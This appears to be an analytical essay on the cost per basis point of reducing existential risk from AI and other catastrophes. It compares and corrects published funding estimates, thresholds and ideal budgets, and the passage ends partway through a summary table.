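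One commenter on the essay called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning an assumption to use until we learn something about the problem. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but it was already obvious that raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would achieve nothing, because neither sum could pay to vaccinate billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would help a great deal. We know much less about the total cost of AI safety, so assuming logarithmic returns is more justified there. But our ignorance isn't evidence that returns are actually logarithmic, and a donor with detailed knowledge of a particular research programme should use that knowledge instead.

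### Early money and later money

In an online discussion of whether reducing existential risk is worthwhile even if one ignores future generations, a participant argued that later money would achieve much less than early money. They guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was very cost-effective, but expected the world to spend at least tens of billions, and perhaps hundreds of billions, over the next few decades. Extra donations would come on top of that spending, and the participant thought their returns were probably 10–100 times lower.

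This is compatible with a curve on which the average is only about ten times the marginal figure. The table below, which assumes a logarithmic curve that starts at $1 million, shows why.

| Total spent | Value of the next dollar, compared with the next dollar at $1 billion | Average divided by marginal |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | The same | 6.9 |
| $10 billion | 10 times lower | 9.2 |
| $100 billion | 100 times lower | 11.5 |

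The value of the next dollar falls in proportion to total spending, so tens or hundreds of billions would reduce it by a factor of 10–100. The average falls too, because it includes more and more of the less effective later dollars. The remark is therefore reasonable as a comparison of earlier with later dollars, but the same factor doesn't convert the field's average cost-effectiveness at any one time into a marginal figure. If anything, the remark understates the decline. Compared with the average over the first billion, the next dollar is 69 times less effective at $10 billion and nearly 700 times less effective at $100 billion.

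The participant also suggested that it might be possible to lower existential risk by one percentage point for $10 billion, but that lowering it by another point might cost more than $100 billion. If the second point costs exactly $100 billion, both estimates fit a logarithmic curve on which $1.1 billion has already been spent and every tenfold increase in total spending lowers risk by one point. That starting amount is plausible, since the participant put spending on the top priorities at less than $300 million a year.

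| Total spent on this curve | Price of the next basis point | Average price of the next full point |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion | $26 million | $100 million per basis point |
| $11.1 billion | $256 million | $1 billion per basis point |
| $111 billion | $2.6 billion | $10 billion per basis point |

The participant calculates that reducing existential risk saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if a basis point costs less than $2.34 billion. The second percentage point costs well below that on average, at $1 billion per basis point. But the cost per basis point rises throughout, so someone who looked only at the average would approve the full $100 billion, even though the last $9 billion or so would buy reductions at more than $2.34 billion per basis point.

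Another participant doubted that the early money had been so well spent. They argued that AI safety did not yet have an agreed approach to its problem, so there may have been no easy discoveries for the first researchers to make. They were also unsure whether anything except recruiting people to the field had done more good than harm. The first participant found this plausible, but still guessed that returns were logarithmic even at low levels of spending, with perhaps slightly increasing returns for the first $100 million or the first 100 people. A third participant noted that cost-effectiveness studies using logarithmic returns had assumed them for only about the first $3 billion of AI safety spending.

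The doubt matters because the past average is an upper limit on the marginal figure only if returns have diminished from the start. If the first $1 billion was mostly spent on training people and working out which questions to ask, it might have reduced the risk very little by itself while making the next $1 billion far more productive. A poor record would then be no reason to expect either poor or good results from the next dollar. But researchers who kept describing earlier spending as groundwork would eventually have to show some results.

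### When returns increase

80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase but thinks this is rare for whole problems and more common within organisations. A research group with one engineer may get little done until it hires a second. A reader of the tractability essay met a more basic obstacle when assessing extreme heat adaptation as a cause, because they could find no organisations working on it to fund. The first grants to such a cause have to create organisations that later grants can support.

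*Against neglectedness* gives other reasons why later work may be better than earlier work. An organisation may have to produce safe, unexciting results before it can take on risky projects with a higher expected value. New technology can make previously impossible work possible, and finding the best projects can take a lot of research. It also gives a reason to doubt that people fund the best projects first. Of 76 British animal charities on a list the author consulted, only four seemed to focus on factory farming, which the author expects most effective altruists to consider by far the most important near-term problem in the area. A newcomer to a field like that could easily do better than the average person already in it.

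The essay's most serious objection concerns work that achieves little until it is complete, such as developing a vaccine or, possibly, making a superintelligent AI safe. Suppose a research programme needs $10 billion and would remove 500 basis points of risk, but only when it finishes. After $9 billion, the average reduction per dollar is zero. The last $1 billion removes all 500 basis points, at $2 million each. The average over the full $10 billion is the right figure for someone who can pay all of it. A donor who gives $100 million of the last $1 billion achieves nothing unless others provide the remaining $900 million, and if they would have provided the full $1 billion anyway, she only saves them money.

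The essay concludes that every dollar spent on such a problem is worth the same, because all of the work is necessary. That is a fair way to share the credit once the work succeeds, but a donor doesn't know beforehand how much money it will take. Suppose the necessary total is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 doublings between $1 million and about $1 trillion. Before anyone starts, each doubling has a 5% chance of finishing the job, so expected returns are logarithmic even though actual returns will be all or nothing. If the field has spent $1 billion without success, about ten doublings remain, and the next has a one in ten chance of finishing the job. An extra $1 billion would then remove 50 basis points in expectation, at $20 million per basis point, even though the field has achieved nothing so far.

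So if only completion counts, past failure is weak evidence that the next dollar will do little good. But it is some evidence that the problem has no solution, which the model above rules out by assuming that $1 trillion is always enough. If there was originally an even chance that no amount of money would work, the chance that the next doubling succeeds is now one in 30 instead of one in ten, and a basis point costs $60 million.

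### Differences between projects

A donor may care more about which project she picks than about how quickly returns diminish. On the post's logarithmic curve, growing the field from 350 workers to 1,100 cuts the next worker's value to about a third. In the post's model of unequal contributions, someone at the 90th percentile averts 269 microdooms, 19 times the 14 averted by someone at the 10th. The median is 31, about a ninth of the mean, so most people in the field fall far below the average even before accounting for diminishing returns.

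These inequalities are assumptions, but other fields show similar ones. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. It also cites a comparison of health treatments in which the best were about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median, though mistakes in the original analysis exaggerated the top result. *Against neglectedness* argues that differences in how well people suit a problem can matter far more than diminishing returns, and that it makes more sense to compare combinations of a person and a cause than causes alone.

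This is good advice for someone choosing a job, but large differences between projects are also one of the main reasons for the curve. How far the next dollar falls below the average depends on how well earlier funders chose. If funders can recognise the best projects, they pay for those first, and what remains is much worse than the average. If they can't tell good projects from bad ones, they fund them in a roughly random order, so the next project has the same expected value as the past ones and the elasticity is close to one.

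Suppose a field has ten possible projects, each costing $10 million. One would reduce risk by 91 basis points, and the other nine by one basis point each. Funders who can identify the best project fund it first, and each later grant removes one basis point. After five grants, they have averaged 19 basis points per grant, but the next grant will remove only one. Funders who choose at random can expect to average ten basis points per grant, and they can also expect ten from the next grant, provided that nobody can tell which earlier grants succeeded.

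AI safety probably falls between these cases. Grantmakers reject many applications and presumably choose better than chance, but they seldom learn how much risk a project removed. A donor who trusts their judgement should expect a large gap between average and marginal returns, and should give to ordinary remaining projects only if she accepts a correspondingly lower expected return. If she thinks she can see something the grantmakers missed, she has less reason to care about the field's curve.

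### From $1 billion to $10,000

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI implies that spending $1 billion lowers existential risk by at least 1 in 100,000. Few donors have that much. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it is approximately correct to scale such estimates down in proportion to the means of an individual philanthropist, whom they call Shivani. If she gives $10,000, a hundred-thousandth of the $1 billion, this scaling implies that she lowers the risk by at least 1 in 10 billion.

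Greaves and MacAskill consider three objections to this. The first is that Shivani might have no way to contribute, but they reply that many organisations accept small donations and would expand if they received more. The second is that tiny probabilities might be a poor basis for decisions, but this concerns expected value in general and has little to do with the returns curve. The third is that returns might increase with scale, so that a small gift achieves less than its proportional share. They don't rule this out, but they think strongly diminishing returns are much more likely, because a rational donor funds the best opportunities first and because researchers have observed diminishing returns in many fields.

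If they are right, scaling down in proportion is too cautious. The $1 billion is a planned sum, and a small donor who gives now provides its first dollars, which are the most effective. On a logarithmic curve, the next dollar is (P/S) / ln(1 + P/S) times as effective as the average dollar of the planned sum, where P is the planned sum and S is what the field has already spent. This ratio is about 1.4 if the field has already spent $1 billion, and about four if it has spent only $100 million.

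A small gift may also be too small to fund anything on its own, but this usually averages out. If a charity can hire another researcher only when it has an extra $150,000, most gifts of $10,000 change nothing. About one in 15 completes the amount and leads to the hire, so the expected effect of a gift is still proportional to its size if the donor doesn't know how close the charity is. A donor who knows that the charity is $10,000 short can do far better, and one who knows that it has more money than it can use should give elsewhere.

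The estimate also applies only at roughly present levels of spending. Greaves and MacAskill say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already devoted 10% of its output to the best long-term projects.

They estimate that NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had spent $71 million tracking large asteroids near Earth by 2012, did as much good per $100 as saving 500 million future lives. This figure uses their main estimate of how many people will live in the future. Finding almost all the remaining asteroids more than 10 km across would, they estimate, cost up to $1.2 billion and do as much good per $100 as saving 300,000 lives, about 1,700 times less.

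## Last dollars, funding thresholds and ideal budgets

Some of the best-known figures in dollars per basis point describe what a funder's last dollars will achieve, the highest price somebody thinks donors should accept, or the budget a whole country should set aside. These figures don't estimate what the next dollar buys, so someone who reads one as a current price can be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

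### The last dollar

Cotra gave her figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, in a January 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, helping it decide how to divide billions of dollars between several broad outlooks on doing good, including longtermism and near-termism. Longtermists put existential risk first because so many people might live in the future. Near-termists are sceptical of that argument and prefer causes such as global poverty and factory farming.

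Open Philanthropy was already confident that it could spend all its money on near-termist causes and still do good. It was less sure about longtermist ones, so Cotra and her colleagues estimated how much a longtermist project would achieve if it could absorb very large sums. They wanted to know the value of the last dollar, the least effective dollar a funder expects to spend before its money runs out. A funder that knows this value can make any grant that beats it and save the rest of its money for later.

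The project they priced was research and development to speed up the response to new pathogens. Cotra called the estimate a conservative lower bound on what extra money could do, and said AI work currently looked more cost-effective. Because the estimate is a lower bound on effectiveness, $20 billion is roughly the most a basis point should cost Open Philanthropy, even after it has used up its better options.

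This figure is very weak evidence about the price of AI work today, because it is a deliberately pessimistic estimate for pandemics and applies to money that a funder spends after funding all the better options. If it did apply to AI work, the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would reduce risk by about a twentieth of a basis point.

One reader of the interview reasonably asked what use a lower bound was, since a funder choosing between grants needs to know how good the last dollar actually is. A project at $15 billion per basis point beats Cotra's figure, but if the last dollars spent actually reduce risk at $200 million per basis point, funding the project would waste nearly all the money. The estimate is more useful for comparing whole causes. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out that $20 billion for a basis point might be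 better than $20 billion for global health, while other work on existential risk achieves far more with the same sum.

Even the comparison with global health depends on whether future people are counted. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability by one basis point would save an expected 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. At $20 billion per basis point, that is $25,000 per life, about five times what the best global health charities spend to save one.

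### What donors said they would pay

Zhang began the 2021 online discussion by asking how much money the effective altruism movement should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. He wanted a funding threshold, the highest price per basis point at which donors should fund a project, because it would let researchers rule out whole topics quickly. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at 1 in a million, which is a hundredth of a basis point. If donors should pay at most $1 billion per basis point, removing the entire asteroid risk is worth no more than $10 million. Finishing the search for large asteroids would fail that test, since it could cost up to $1.2 billion, more than 100 times as much.

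Zhang's own answer depended on the price and on how firm the evidence was:

- At about $100 million per basis point, he was comfortable funding a project if the estimate was resilient, meaning that further research was unlikely to change it much.
- At $300 million, he leaned towards funding it if the opportunity would soon disappear.
- At $1 billion, he leaned slightly against, but favoured research and seed money in case the movement became richer.
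- Far above $10 billion, he was against funding it.

He started from a project that people he knew had recently begun to consider worth funding, and worked backwards to the price this implied. He then adjusted for his own optimism about the project and about how much money the movement would have. A friend reached slightly smaller figures by dividing all the movement's money by the remaining risk and correcting for the difference between average and marginal projects. Like Sempere's average for future spending, both estimates depend on how much money donors have.

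Other participants used very different methods.

| Method | Price per basis point |
|---|---|
| Value the lives of 7 billion people at $5,000 each | $3.5 billion |
| Count that value again for every future year, discounted at 5% a year | $70 billion |
| Assume that grants from one longtermist fund save present lives 10–100 times as cheaply as global health grants | $34 million to $340 million |
| Guess how much the risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion | $154 million |
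| Ask how much longtermist funding one would give up for a basis point | $25 million to $50 million |
| Gut feeling | $1 billion |

The first two rows show what a reduction is worth, and would be the same even if nobody knew how to reduce the risk. The third restates an assumption about the fund, and the participant who made the calculation introduced it as a deliberately wrong method.

The fourth is the most informative because it is about what money achieves. The participant imagined that the movement had $50 billion and that the risk over the next century was 10%. They guessed that the risk would be 10.13% if the movement lost $2 billion, and 17% if it lost everything. The last $2 billion therefore removes 13 basis points at $154 million each, while the whole $50 billion removes 700 at an average of $71 million each. The $154 million figure is another last-dollar estimate, about 130 times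 lower than Cotra's. The participant rightly concluded that donors should fund anything cheaper than $154 million per basis point, and that most of what they were already funding was probably cheaper.

The fifth row shows how much a well-informed person's threshold can change within a few minutes when the question is worded differently. The participant first asked themselves what sum would comfortably buy a basis point, and answered $50 million. They then asked whether they would take that much from good longtermist organisations for one basis point, decided they would not, and halved the figure.

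In September 2022, Zhang added a warning that his numbers were off-the-cuff and "very not robust". He now saw more reasons to think that reducing risk cost more than he had said than to think it cost less. He also worried that further writing and large decisions based on his numbers would cause information cascades, in which people trust a figure because others have used it, even though it all comes from one guess. That worry was justified. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* lists past thresholds that include one person's private estimates for the whole movement, which were worked out backwards from Zhang's.

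A charity evaluator then took the median of the answers, £750 million (about $1 billion) per basis point, and proposed it as a tentative standard for longtermist charities. But this median has no clear meaning, because some participants estimated what lives are worth, others what projects cost, and others what cost donors should accept. If more participants had multiplied the world's population by $5,000, the standard would have risen even though the available projects were the same.

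The evaluator noticed that all the answers were below its own valuation, which started at £4 billion per basis point, and guessed that participants had lowered theirs to account for uncertainty without saying so. A simpler explanation is that many of them named the price they hoped to pay, which should be lower than what a basis point is worth to them. One commenter asked why a donor needed a threshold at all, when she could fund the most cost-effective projects first and stop when her money ran out. If she can rank the projects, she doesn't need to set a threshold, because the price of the last project she can afford becomes one. She needs to guess that price in advance only to decide whether to spend now or wait.

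### Worth, parity and price

Sempere distinguishes three questions that people answer with a dollar figure for existential risk. The table applies them to one basis point, counting only the 8 billion people now alive and assuming they have an average of 32.5 years left to live.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are the lives worth? | 800,000 lives × 32.5 years × $50,000–100,000 a year | $1.3 trillion to $2.6 trillion |
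| At what price would this match global health charities? | 800,000 lives × $5,000 | $4 billion |
| What is the cheapest way to buy the reduction? | Depends on the projects available | Perhaps tens or hundreds of millions |

Donors need the second answer to choose between malaria nets and AI safety, and the third to choose between two AI safety projects. Sempere suspects that confusion between these questions has led people to overvalue longtermist projects. He once estimated that a good pair of headphones was worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him in better mental health and productivity, and he would pay $6,000 if he had to. But paying that much would be foolish, because excellent headphones cost less than $500. Similarly, a project that removes a basis point of risk for $3 billion looks like a bargain compared with trillions of dollars' worth of lives, but it is a poor buy if another project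 does the same for $100 million.

Sempere also proposes an upper limit of about $3 billion per basis point, above which he would definitely not fund a project. He imagines the largest effort humanity could plausibly organise against a threat such as misaligned AI, with 10 to 100 million people each earning $20,000 to $200,000 a year for 5 to 50 years. Values near the middle of those ranges give about $32 trillion. He assumes the effort would lower the risk from 100% to zero, so each of the 10,000 basis points costs $3.2 billion. The full range is $400 million to $23 billion.

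He concedes that a limit on what humanity could spend does not logically bind a small group of donors, who may care more about the future. He keeps it because a project that costs more could not solve the problem even if the whole world paid for it. The limit also depends heavily on the assumption that catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If the risk started at 10%, the same effort could remove at most 1,000 basis points, so the limit would rise to $32 billion per basis point and Cotra's $20 billion would fall below it. The $3 billion limit is therefore a rough way to discard hopeless projects early. Sempere's own threshold for funding a project enthusiastically is much stricter, at $5.4 million.

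### A threshold entered as an estimate

The table of costs per life saved that puts global health at about $4,500 also has a row for existential risk in general. That row divides Zhang's $100 million to $1 billion per basis point by 800,000 lives, which gives $125 to $1,250 per life. On those figures, saving a life through the best global health charities costs about 4 to 36 times as much as saving the life of someone now alive by preventing existential catastrophe.

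A commenter objected that Zhang had said what donors should be willing to pay, but not whether any project was available at that price. Proposing that GiveWell recommend only charities that save a life for $500 would not create such charities. The commenter also suspected that Zhang's threshold already assumed that future lives matter, which would make it unsuitable for a table about the present generation. Another objection was that some projects only stop a disaster from causing extinction. Most people alive would still die in the disaster, so dividing by 800,000 exaggerates the number of lives saved.

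One participant replied that the division was correct if the reduction is absolute and nearly everyone would die. The commenter agreed, since the complaint had been about where the $100 million came from. Zhang joined the discussion and thought the table's method was not clearly wrong. He had based his threshold on how much money longtermist donors had. He found it unsurprising that their best projects might also save present lives more cheaply than global health charities, which have to meet a much higher standard of evidence. He thought the main question was how heavily to penalise weak evidence, since GiveWell's analysis rested on years of dedicated work, while much of his own estimate had come from one afternoon of fairly clear thinking.

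The commenter was right about the table. A threshold equals the marginal price only if donors can recognise every project that meets it, have enough money to fund them all, and stop there. The next basis point costs less than the threshold if donors still have better projects to fund, and more if no available project meets it. Zhang's reply makes it plausible that some projects beat $1,250 per life, but his threshold doesn't show whether any do.

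### A budget for a government

To decide how much to spend in total, a government can keep funding programmes until the next one would cost more than it is worth. Shulman and Thornley argue that this test alone would justify governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now, even if future generations count for nothing.

Their $646 billion valuation starts from each American's chance of dying if a global catastrophe occurs, which is at least 5 in 9 because the world has fewer than 9 billion people. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by the minimum 0.1 percentage points therefore saves an expected 181,500 lives among 330 million Americans, worth $1.27 trillion before discounting. About 80% of the discounted value goes to people already alive.

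Shulman and Thornley use deliberately cautious inputs. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which makes the benefits more than five times the $400 billion cost. Also valuing a life at $11.8 million instead of $7 million, and using a discount rate of 3% instead of 7%, makes the benefits more than 20 times the cost.

We can infer little about the price of reducing AI risk from the package. The items they list add up to about $320 billion, most of it for biosecurity. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, and the total doesn't show how much of the package's risk reduction that money would buy. At their cautious valuation of about $65 billion per basis point, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced risk by about 0.15 basis points.

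The ideal budget also depends on whose lives count. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or $100 billion per basis point. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, but several countries could sensibly share the cost. They also warn longtermists against counting a project's benefits to future generations and then telling a government that the project passes a test designed for benefits to present citizens. Most citizens would not accept the spending that counting future generations would justify.

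### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* calculates an ideal budget for AI alone. Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a 0.3% risk of death, and asks what a similar calculation implies for AI. In his model, people choose how much of their income to spend over roughly the next decade to lower a risk that arrives at the end of it. Spending more leaves them less to consume now but makes them more likely to survive.

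Let p₀ be the risk without any spending, m the share of it that money could ever remove, h the share of that removable part that one year's national output would eliminate, and x the total spending in years of output. The remaining risk p₁ is then:

p₁ = p₀ × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − h)^x]

In his baseline, Jones sets p₀ at 1% and both m and h at a half. Spending one year's output lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's lowers it to 0.625%. Each further year's output removes half of the remaining removable risk. His value of $10 million per life is about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption.

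With these inputs, he finds that the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the ideal share is 8.3%. He then draws the inputs at random ten million times, with a starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The ideal budget is at least 1% of output in 65% of the draws and averages 8.1%. In 33% of the draws, the ideal budget is zero, because the risk is very low or money does too little to reduce it.

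These budgets are larger than the model's inputs justify. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs 1.58 years' output, or about $134,000 per person, and lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model expresses spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life as a multiple of one year's income. Solving Jones's equation with that mismatch reproduces his 15.8%.

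Measuring both over ten years makes lives count for a tenth as much, and the baseline ideal budget falls to zero. With the other inputs unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Only about 15% of the random draws would then justify any spending, though about half would if the starting risk could be as high as 10%.

Jones's broader conclusion may still hold, because he considers 1% conservative and cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Under the corrected model, the ideal budget is 8.3% of output a year at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. The paper gives these budgets for risks ten times smaller. But the survey's figures are for AI risk in general, and the model's input should be only the risk within about a decade.

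The more important assumption is h, for which Jones has no direct evidence. In slides from August 2025, Jones equates a third of 1% of output with $100 billion, so a year's output is about $30 trillion. If spending a full year's output removes 25 basis points of risk, each costs $1.2 trillion, more than 40,000 times Sempere's median for past AI safety work. A basis point is worth about $330 billion to Americans at $10 million per life, so spending would be a mistake at $1.2 trillion per basis point but an excellent investment at anything near Sempere's median. Jones calls $100 billion of spending "straightforward to justify", and it would be if the money removed at least 0.3 basis points.

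### A harder problem can deserve a bigger budget

An ideal budget is a poor guide to what one more worker or dollar achieves, as a careers adviser's example shows. One person believes that 100 more workers would eliminate some risk, leaving nothing for a 101st to do. Another believes that the next worker would achieve only a tenth as much as the first person thinks, but that there would be useful work for about a million more. If the risk is serious enough, the second person should want 10,000 times as many workers as the first. But someone who joins today would do ten times as much good if the first person is right than if the second is.

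The adviser sometimes told people that extra workers would make slower progress on climate change than those people expected, and they replied that the world should then put more effort into it. They could be right about that and still have less reason to work on it themselves. A commenter added an exception. If hundreds of others are about to start work on the easy problem, they will soon fill the 100 useful places, and a newcomer might do more good on the hard one.

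This matters for the claim in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) that AI safety is underfunded more than a thousandfold. The post takes Jones's ideal budget to be 1–8% of output, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, and puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. By these figures, the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times what the whole world spent that year.

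Both sides of that comparison need correcting. If 1% of output is $290 billion, 8% is $2.3 trillion. Spending has also grown, and Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million in 2024. The post's own range of budgets is about 160 to 830 times the $1.8 billion that eleven funders expect to give in 2026, which excludes anything AI companies spend. Jones's 1% is also not a minimum, since the recommended spending is zero in a third of his draws, and would be zero in most of them once the units match.

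Even if an ideal budget were 1,000 times the present one, the next dollar would not necessarily be 1,000 times as effective as the last dollar of that budget. On Jones's curve, with his published baseline, the last dollar of the ideal budget still removes a third as much risk as the first. On a logarithmic curve, the last dollar would remove only a thousandth as much as the next dollar does today.

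The size of the gap also depends on which value of a basis point sets the spending limit. The earlier estimate for 1,100 people put the field's total spending at $660 million and the cost of the next basis point at about $154 million. If returns are logarithmic, that cost rises in proportion to total spending, and spending should stop growing when the next basis point costs as much as it is worth.

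| Value of one basis point | Ideal total spending | Multiple of the $660 million |
|---|---|---|
| $330 billion (American lives at $10 million each) | $1.4 trillion | 2,100 |
| $65 billion (Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation) | $280 billion | 420 |
| $4 billion (present lives worldwide at $5,000 each) | $17 billion | 26 |
| $1 billion (the charity evaluator's median) | $4.3 billion | 6.5 |

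On this curve, the extra $1.4 trillion would remove only about 33 basis points of risk, roughly as much as the first $660 million did, even though the first row would support a headline about thousandfold underfunding.

A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post pointed out that charities can save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life that Jones uses. The reply was that Jones was writing for policymakers, who apply such values to their own citizens, and was not comparing causes for donors. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it also means that a donor who could give to malaria nets instead should use the third row, where the ideal total is 26 times what the field has spent. She should still check what her next dollar would buy.

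## Published figures restated on one scale

The ten published figures in the table below range from $1 million to $20 billion per basis point, a 20,000-fold difference.

| Source | Claim | Kind | Relative or absolute | Baseline | Period | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | The field has removed 0.01–2 points | Past average | Absolute | Not needed | Unclear | $27 million (median) |
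| Greaves and MacAskill | $1 billion removes at least 1% | Planned-sum average | Relative | 0.1% | Century | $10 billion at most |
| Wiblin | Doubling $10 million a year removes about 1% | Planned-sum average | Relative | 1–10% | Century | $1–10 million |
| 80,000 Hours | $100 million a year reduces risk by 1% | Planned-sum average | Unclear | 10%, added later | Century, added later | $300 million or $30 million |
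| Post on AI safety careers | One more worker averts 49 microdooms | Next worker | Absolute | Above 20% | Unclear | $1.2 million |
| Rethink Priorities, AI megaproject | $8–20 billion reduces risk by 0.6% | Planned-sum average | Relative | Set by the user | Century | $1.6–4 million, according to Sempere |
| Rethink Priorities, nine scenarios | $1 billion removes 0.2–7.2 basis points | Hypothetical average | Absolute | Not needed | 120–180 years | $140 million to $5 billion |
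| Cotra | $200 trillion per world saved | Last dollar | Absolute | Not needed | Unclear | $20 billion |
| Zhang | Fund projects up to about this price | Threshold | Absolute | Not needed | Century | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Jones | Spending 5% of output a year could be justified | Ideal budget | Absolute | 1% | Two decades | None |

The careers post gives no price, so the table assumes that a worker costs $600,000, or $150,000 a year for four years. The post is the only source here that directly estimates what the next unit of effort would achieve.

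Zhang's threshold and Jones's budget aren't cost estimates. Cotra's figure is a bound for pandemic work, and the nine scenarios describe imaginary projects to reduce existential risk in general. That leaves six estimates for AI, and in one of them the price doesn't follow from the claim given with it.

### What Rethink Priorities' 0.6% means

Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model is software that compares charitable projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. One of its ready-made examples is an AI "megaproject" costing $8 billion to $20 billion. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reports that this project reduces existential risk by 0.6%, at $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, which would cost $133 million to $333 million each. To match the reported cost per basis point, the project would have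 to reduce existential risk by 5,000 basis points, or 50 percentage points.

We need to know what the 0.6% is a percentage of before we can fault the arithmetic. The software's wording is confusing because it describes a smaller AI project as reducing "absolute existential risk by a factor" between 0.000001 and 0.000055, although a factor normally describes a relative change. In the launch post, Rethink Priorities states more clearly that it measures effectiveness by the "proportional reduction of yearly risk", so the effect is relative.

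The gap is wider if the 0.6% is relative. At a 10% baseline, 0.6% of the risk is six basis points, which cost $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion each. Even if catastrophe were certain, 0.6% of the risk would be only 60 basis points.

The participant who worked out the 0.6% in a discussion of the model described it as the reduction in risk over the whole century. One other reading, in which the project takes 0.6 percentage points off the risk in every year of the century, comes close to Sempere's price, because the project could then prevent a catastrophe in about 45% of worlds. But that reading requires a starting annual risk of at least 0.6%, and Rethink Priorities assumed a fairly low yearly risk.

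The published price is wrong on any reasonable reading, probably because of a lost percent sign. The model gives the megaproject a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 30% chance that it raises the risk, by 30% as much as success would have lowered it. The 0.6% leaves out this possible harm, and including it lowers the reduction to about 0.5%. Entering 0.5 instead of 0.5% then gives exactly the published $1.6 million to $4 million. This is only a guess, and Sempere mentions the chance of harm separately, so the match may be a coincidence.

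The corrected price isn't Rethink Priorities' considered view either. The team had hoped to supply authoritative default values but couldn't agree on them, and told users to put "very little trust" in the defaults. The model reports its results per $1,000 "on the current margin", but its price is an average over a planned project of at least $8 billion, which is at least 12 times the $660 million estimated earlier for everyone in the field so far.

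### Newer claims and what they leave out

*The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an appeal for more government spending, makes an unusually clear marginal and relative claim: spending 10% more on AI risk would reduce that risk by at least 5%. But it gives no baseline for the 5%. The letter puts alignment funding at $100 million to $200 million, so 10% more is $10 million to $20 million. If the baseline risk is 10%, a 5% reduction is 50 basis points, which would cost $200,000 to $400,000 each, less than anything in the table.

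The letter derives the 5% from an analogy with the military. It supposes that 10% more military spending reduces military risk by 10%, and allows a 50% chance that AI spending is equally effective. If returns diminish, the field must already have removed at least five percentage points of risk, ten times what the extra 10% would remove. That is more than twice Sempere's most generous guess.

*$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a pitch for a campaign against artificial superintelligence, gives a yearly cost and a chance of success. The price per basis point of risk reduction also depends on how many years the campaign lasts, how much of the risk a ban would remove, and the baseline risk. Suppose the baseline is 10%. If the campaign takes five years and a ban would halve the risk, $250 million buys an expected reduction of 50 basis points, at $5 million each. If it takes ten years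 and a ban would remove only a tenth of the risk, the price is $50 million per basis point. One reader complained that the headline's only support was a footnote attributing the probabilities mostly to gut feeling, and the authors changed the title.

Some recent donation advice covers marginal spending but doesn't estimate what a given reduction in risk would cost. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, which Rethink Priorities commissioned from Dickens, reviews 34 areas of work and 77 organisations to look for places where the next dollar or worker would most reduce risk. Rethink Priorities has since launched a Cross-Cause Fund for donors who want to give where "a marginal dollar" does the most good. The fund's model allocates money in steps of $2 million and lowers its estimate of each recipient's cost-effectiveness as that recipient receives more.

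Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* for the fund gives no price per basis point and doesn't specify whether reductions in extinction risk are relative or absolute. It warns that small changes in the shares of total risk from AI, biology and nuclear war can shift large parts of the allocation. This suggests the reductions are relative, because the split would matter much less if each project removed a fixed number of percentage points. The starting estimates mix historical and forward-looking data, so some of them may be averages even though the model applies diminishing returns.

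### Six estimates at a 10% baseline

The six AI estimates can be restated as the price of the next basis point today, under these assumptions:

- The risk from AI this century is 10%.
- A relative claim removes the same share of the risk at any baseline. The careers post assumes that safety work could remove 20 points of a risk of at least 20%, so it becomes 10 points here. Sempere's figure is absolute and has no AI baseline, so it stays as it is.
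- Returns are logarithmic and start with the first worker, so the next basis point costs seven times the past average.
- Total effort so far is $660 million, for 1,100 people at $600,000 each. It was $240 million when the field had 400 people, which serves as the starting point for Greaves and MacAskill, 80,000 Hours and Rethink Priorities. The careers post starts from 350 people, or $210 million, and Wiblin from $10 million.
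- Sempere's field is about the present size.
- The 80,000 Hours estimate is relative and covers $3 billion over 30 years.
- Where a source gives a range, the table uses the geometric mean of its ends.

If a source claims that spending P on top of S₀ would remove b basis points, and total spending is now S, then:

price of the next basis point = S × ln(1 + P/S₀) / b

For Greaves and MacAskill, b is 10 at the common baseline, so the price is $660 million × ln(1 + 1,000/240) / 10, or about $108 million.

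All prices in the next table are in millions of dollars per basis point. Rethink Priorities' 0.6% is treated as percentage points in the first column, because the source gives no baseline, and as relative in the later columns.

| Estimate | As stated | At a 10% baseline | Next dollar at the time | Next dollar at present effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | 27 | 27 | 190 | 190 |
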